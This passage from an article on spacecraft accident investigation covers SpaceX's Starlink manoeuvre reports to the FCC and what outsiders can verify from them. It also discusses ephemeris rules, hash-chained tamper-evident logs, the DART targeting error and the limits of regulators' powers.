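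The reports let outsiders, such as journalists and rivals, follow changes in the fleet over several years without the company's permission. Space Intel Report records 2,219 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2021, about a ninety-third of the number in the six months to May 2026. In 2022 SpaceX was moving its satellites at a collision probability of 1 in 100,000, about 33 times its present threshold.

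The reports are much less useful for reviewing a particular decision. SpaceX gives totals, so the public can't look up an individual burn with its CDM, software version and result. The FCC also asks how many conjunctions SpaceX identified, but the company gives its number of manoeuvres instead, so outsiders can't calculate how often the software took no action. SpaceX keeps its miss-distance rules private, so an outsider couldn't rerun a decision even with the right CDM. SpaceX attributes all four recent hardware failures to "suspected hardware failure" and describes almost the same remedy for each.

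Outsiders can verify some of the contents. Public tracking data can confirm that a satellite has re-entered, and a researcher could detect many burns by comparing successive predicted paths. But an avoidance burn can look just like a routine correction, and Starlink satellites make small corrections constantly. Outsiders therefore have to rely on SpaceX for the number of avoidance manoeuvres.

SpaceX has complained since at least 2022 that few other operators have to disclose as much. It wants the rule to cover operators that hold foreign licences but sell services in the United States. SpaceX would gain commercially if its competitors took on the same paperwork, but it has a point. A company that publishes 22 failed manoeuvres looks worse than one that publishes nothing, even if the second company's record is poorer.

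A new FCC rule requires operators to file ephemerides (lists of a satellite's predicted positions), which FOD News says was previously only a best practice. This only partly answers the complaint, because ephemerides show other operators where a satellite is going but not how often its avoidance system failed. The FCC has opened a further consultation on sharing and reporting ephemerides. To make companies comparable, it would also need common definitions, because an operator with a loose threshold for manoeuvring would report few manoeuvres and could look safer than a cautious one.

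### Logs that reveal tampering

An operator that controls its own records could change them after an accident, so The Space Review's proposal for military spacecraft calls for "immutable" and "cryptographically secured" records.

One established way to build such a log uses a hash, a short digital fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. The software calculates

fingerprint *n* = hash of (entry *n* + fingerprint *n* − 1)

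Each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it, so changing the threshold in entry 50 later would change every fingerprint from 50 onwards. The operator could hide a change by recalculating them all, so the spacecraft should regularly send its latest fingerprint to somebody the operator doesn't control, such as a regulator. A common type of fingerprint is 32 bytes, which even the slow probe described above could send in about a quarter of a second.

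A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the log entries, so a company or armed force with secrets to protect can keep the entries private and still prove later that it hasn't altered them. An investigator who obtains the log can check whether it matches the fingerprints.

However, calling the log "immutable" is an overstatement. Fingerprints can expose a change, but they can't prevent the operator from deleting the log or restore what it contained. Entries made since the last contact also can't be checked against any outside record, and they may matter most if the spacecraft is then lost.

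A secure log can also be wrong. DART's software would have recorded its target as 130 metres away when the two spacecraft collided. Investigators found the error because they could compare the software's estimate with other evidence, so raw sensor readings and independent tracking are at least as valuable as cryptography. A cryptographic fingerprint also can't recover the options the software rejected if it wasn't designed to record them.

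These logs are still worth having, because they cost very little and give two operators one less reason to distrust each other's accounts. In most of the accidents described here, though, nobody seems to have falsified anything. The problems were missing checks, missing data and bad assumptions, so operators would gain more from recording the fields investigators need than from sealing logs that lack them.

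### Who can act on the findings

An investigator may be able to answer all four questions but have no power to act on the answers. The NTSB works this way by design. It can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. It makes recommendations, and the FAA decides whether to turn them into rules. This separation encourages witnesses to talk, but it also lets a regulator ignore good advice.

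A regulator can also impose a penalty without a deep investigation. In 2023 Dish Network agreed to pay the FCC $150,000 because it had left a retired satellite well below the disposal orbit it had promised. The FCC needed to know only where the satellite was and what the licence required. Exceeding the 100-year limit on failed Starlink satellites would likewise halt launches, whatever caused the failures. Simple triggers like these are quick to apply and hard to dispute, but the Starlink limit depends on figures that SpaceX calculates itself.

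A space accident board would need a regulator that is willing to act on its reports and has authority over the operator. The FCC can stop SpaceX from launching more satellites, but if a foreign operator has no American licence or customers, the FCC can do little more than send its findings to that operator's government.
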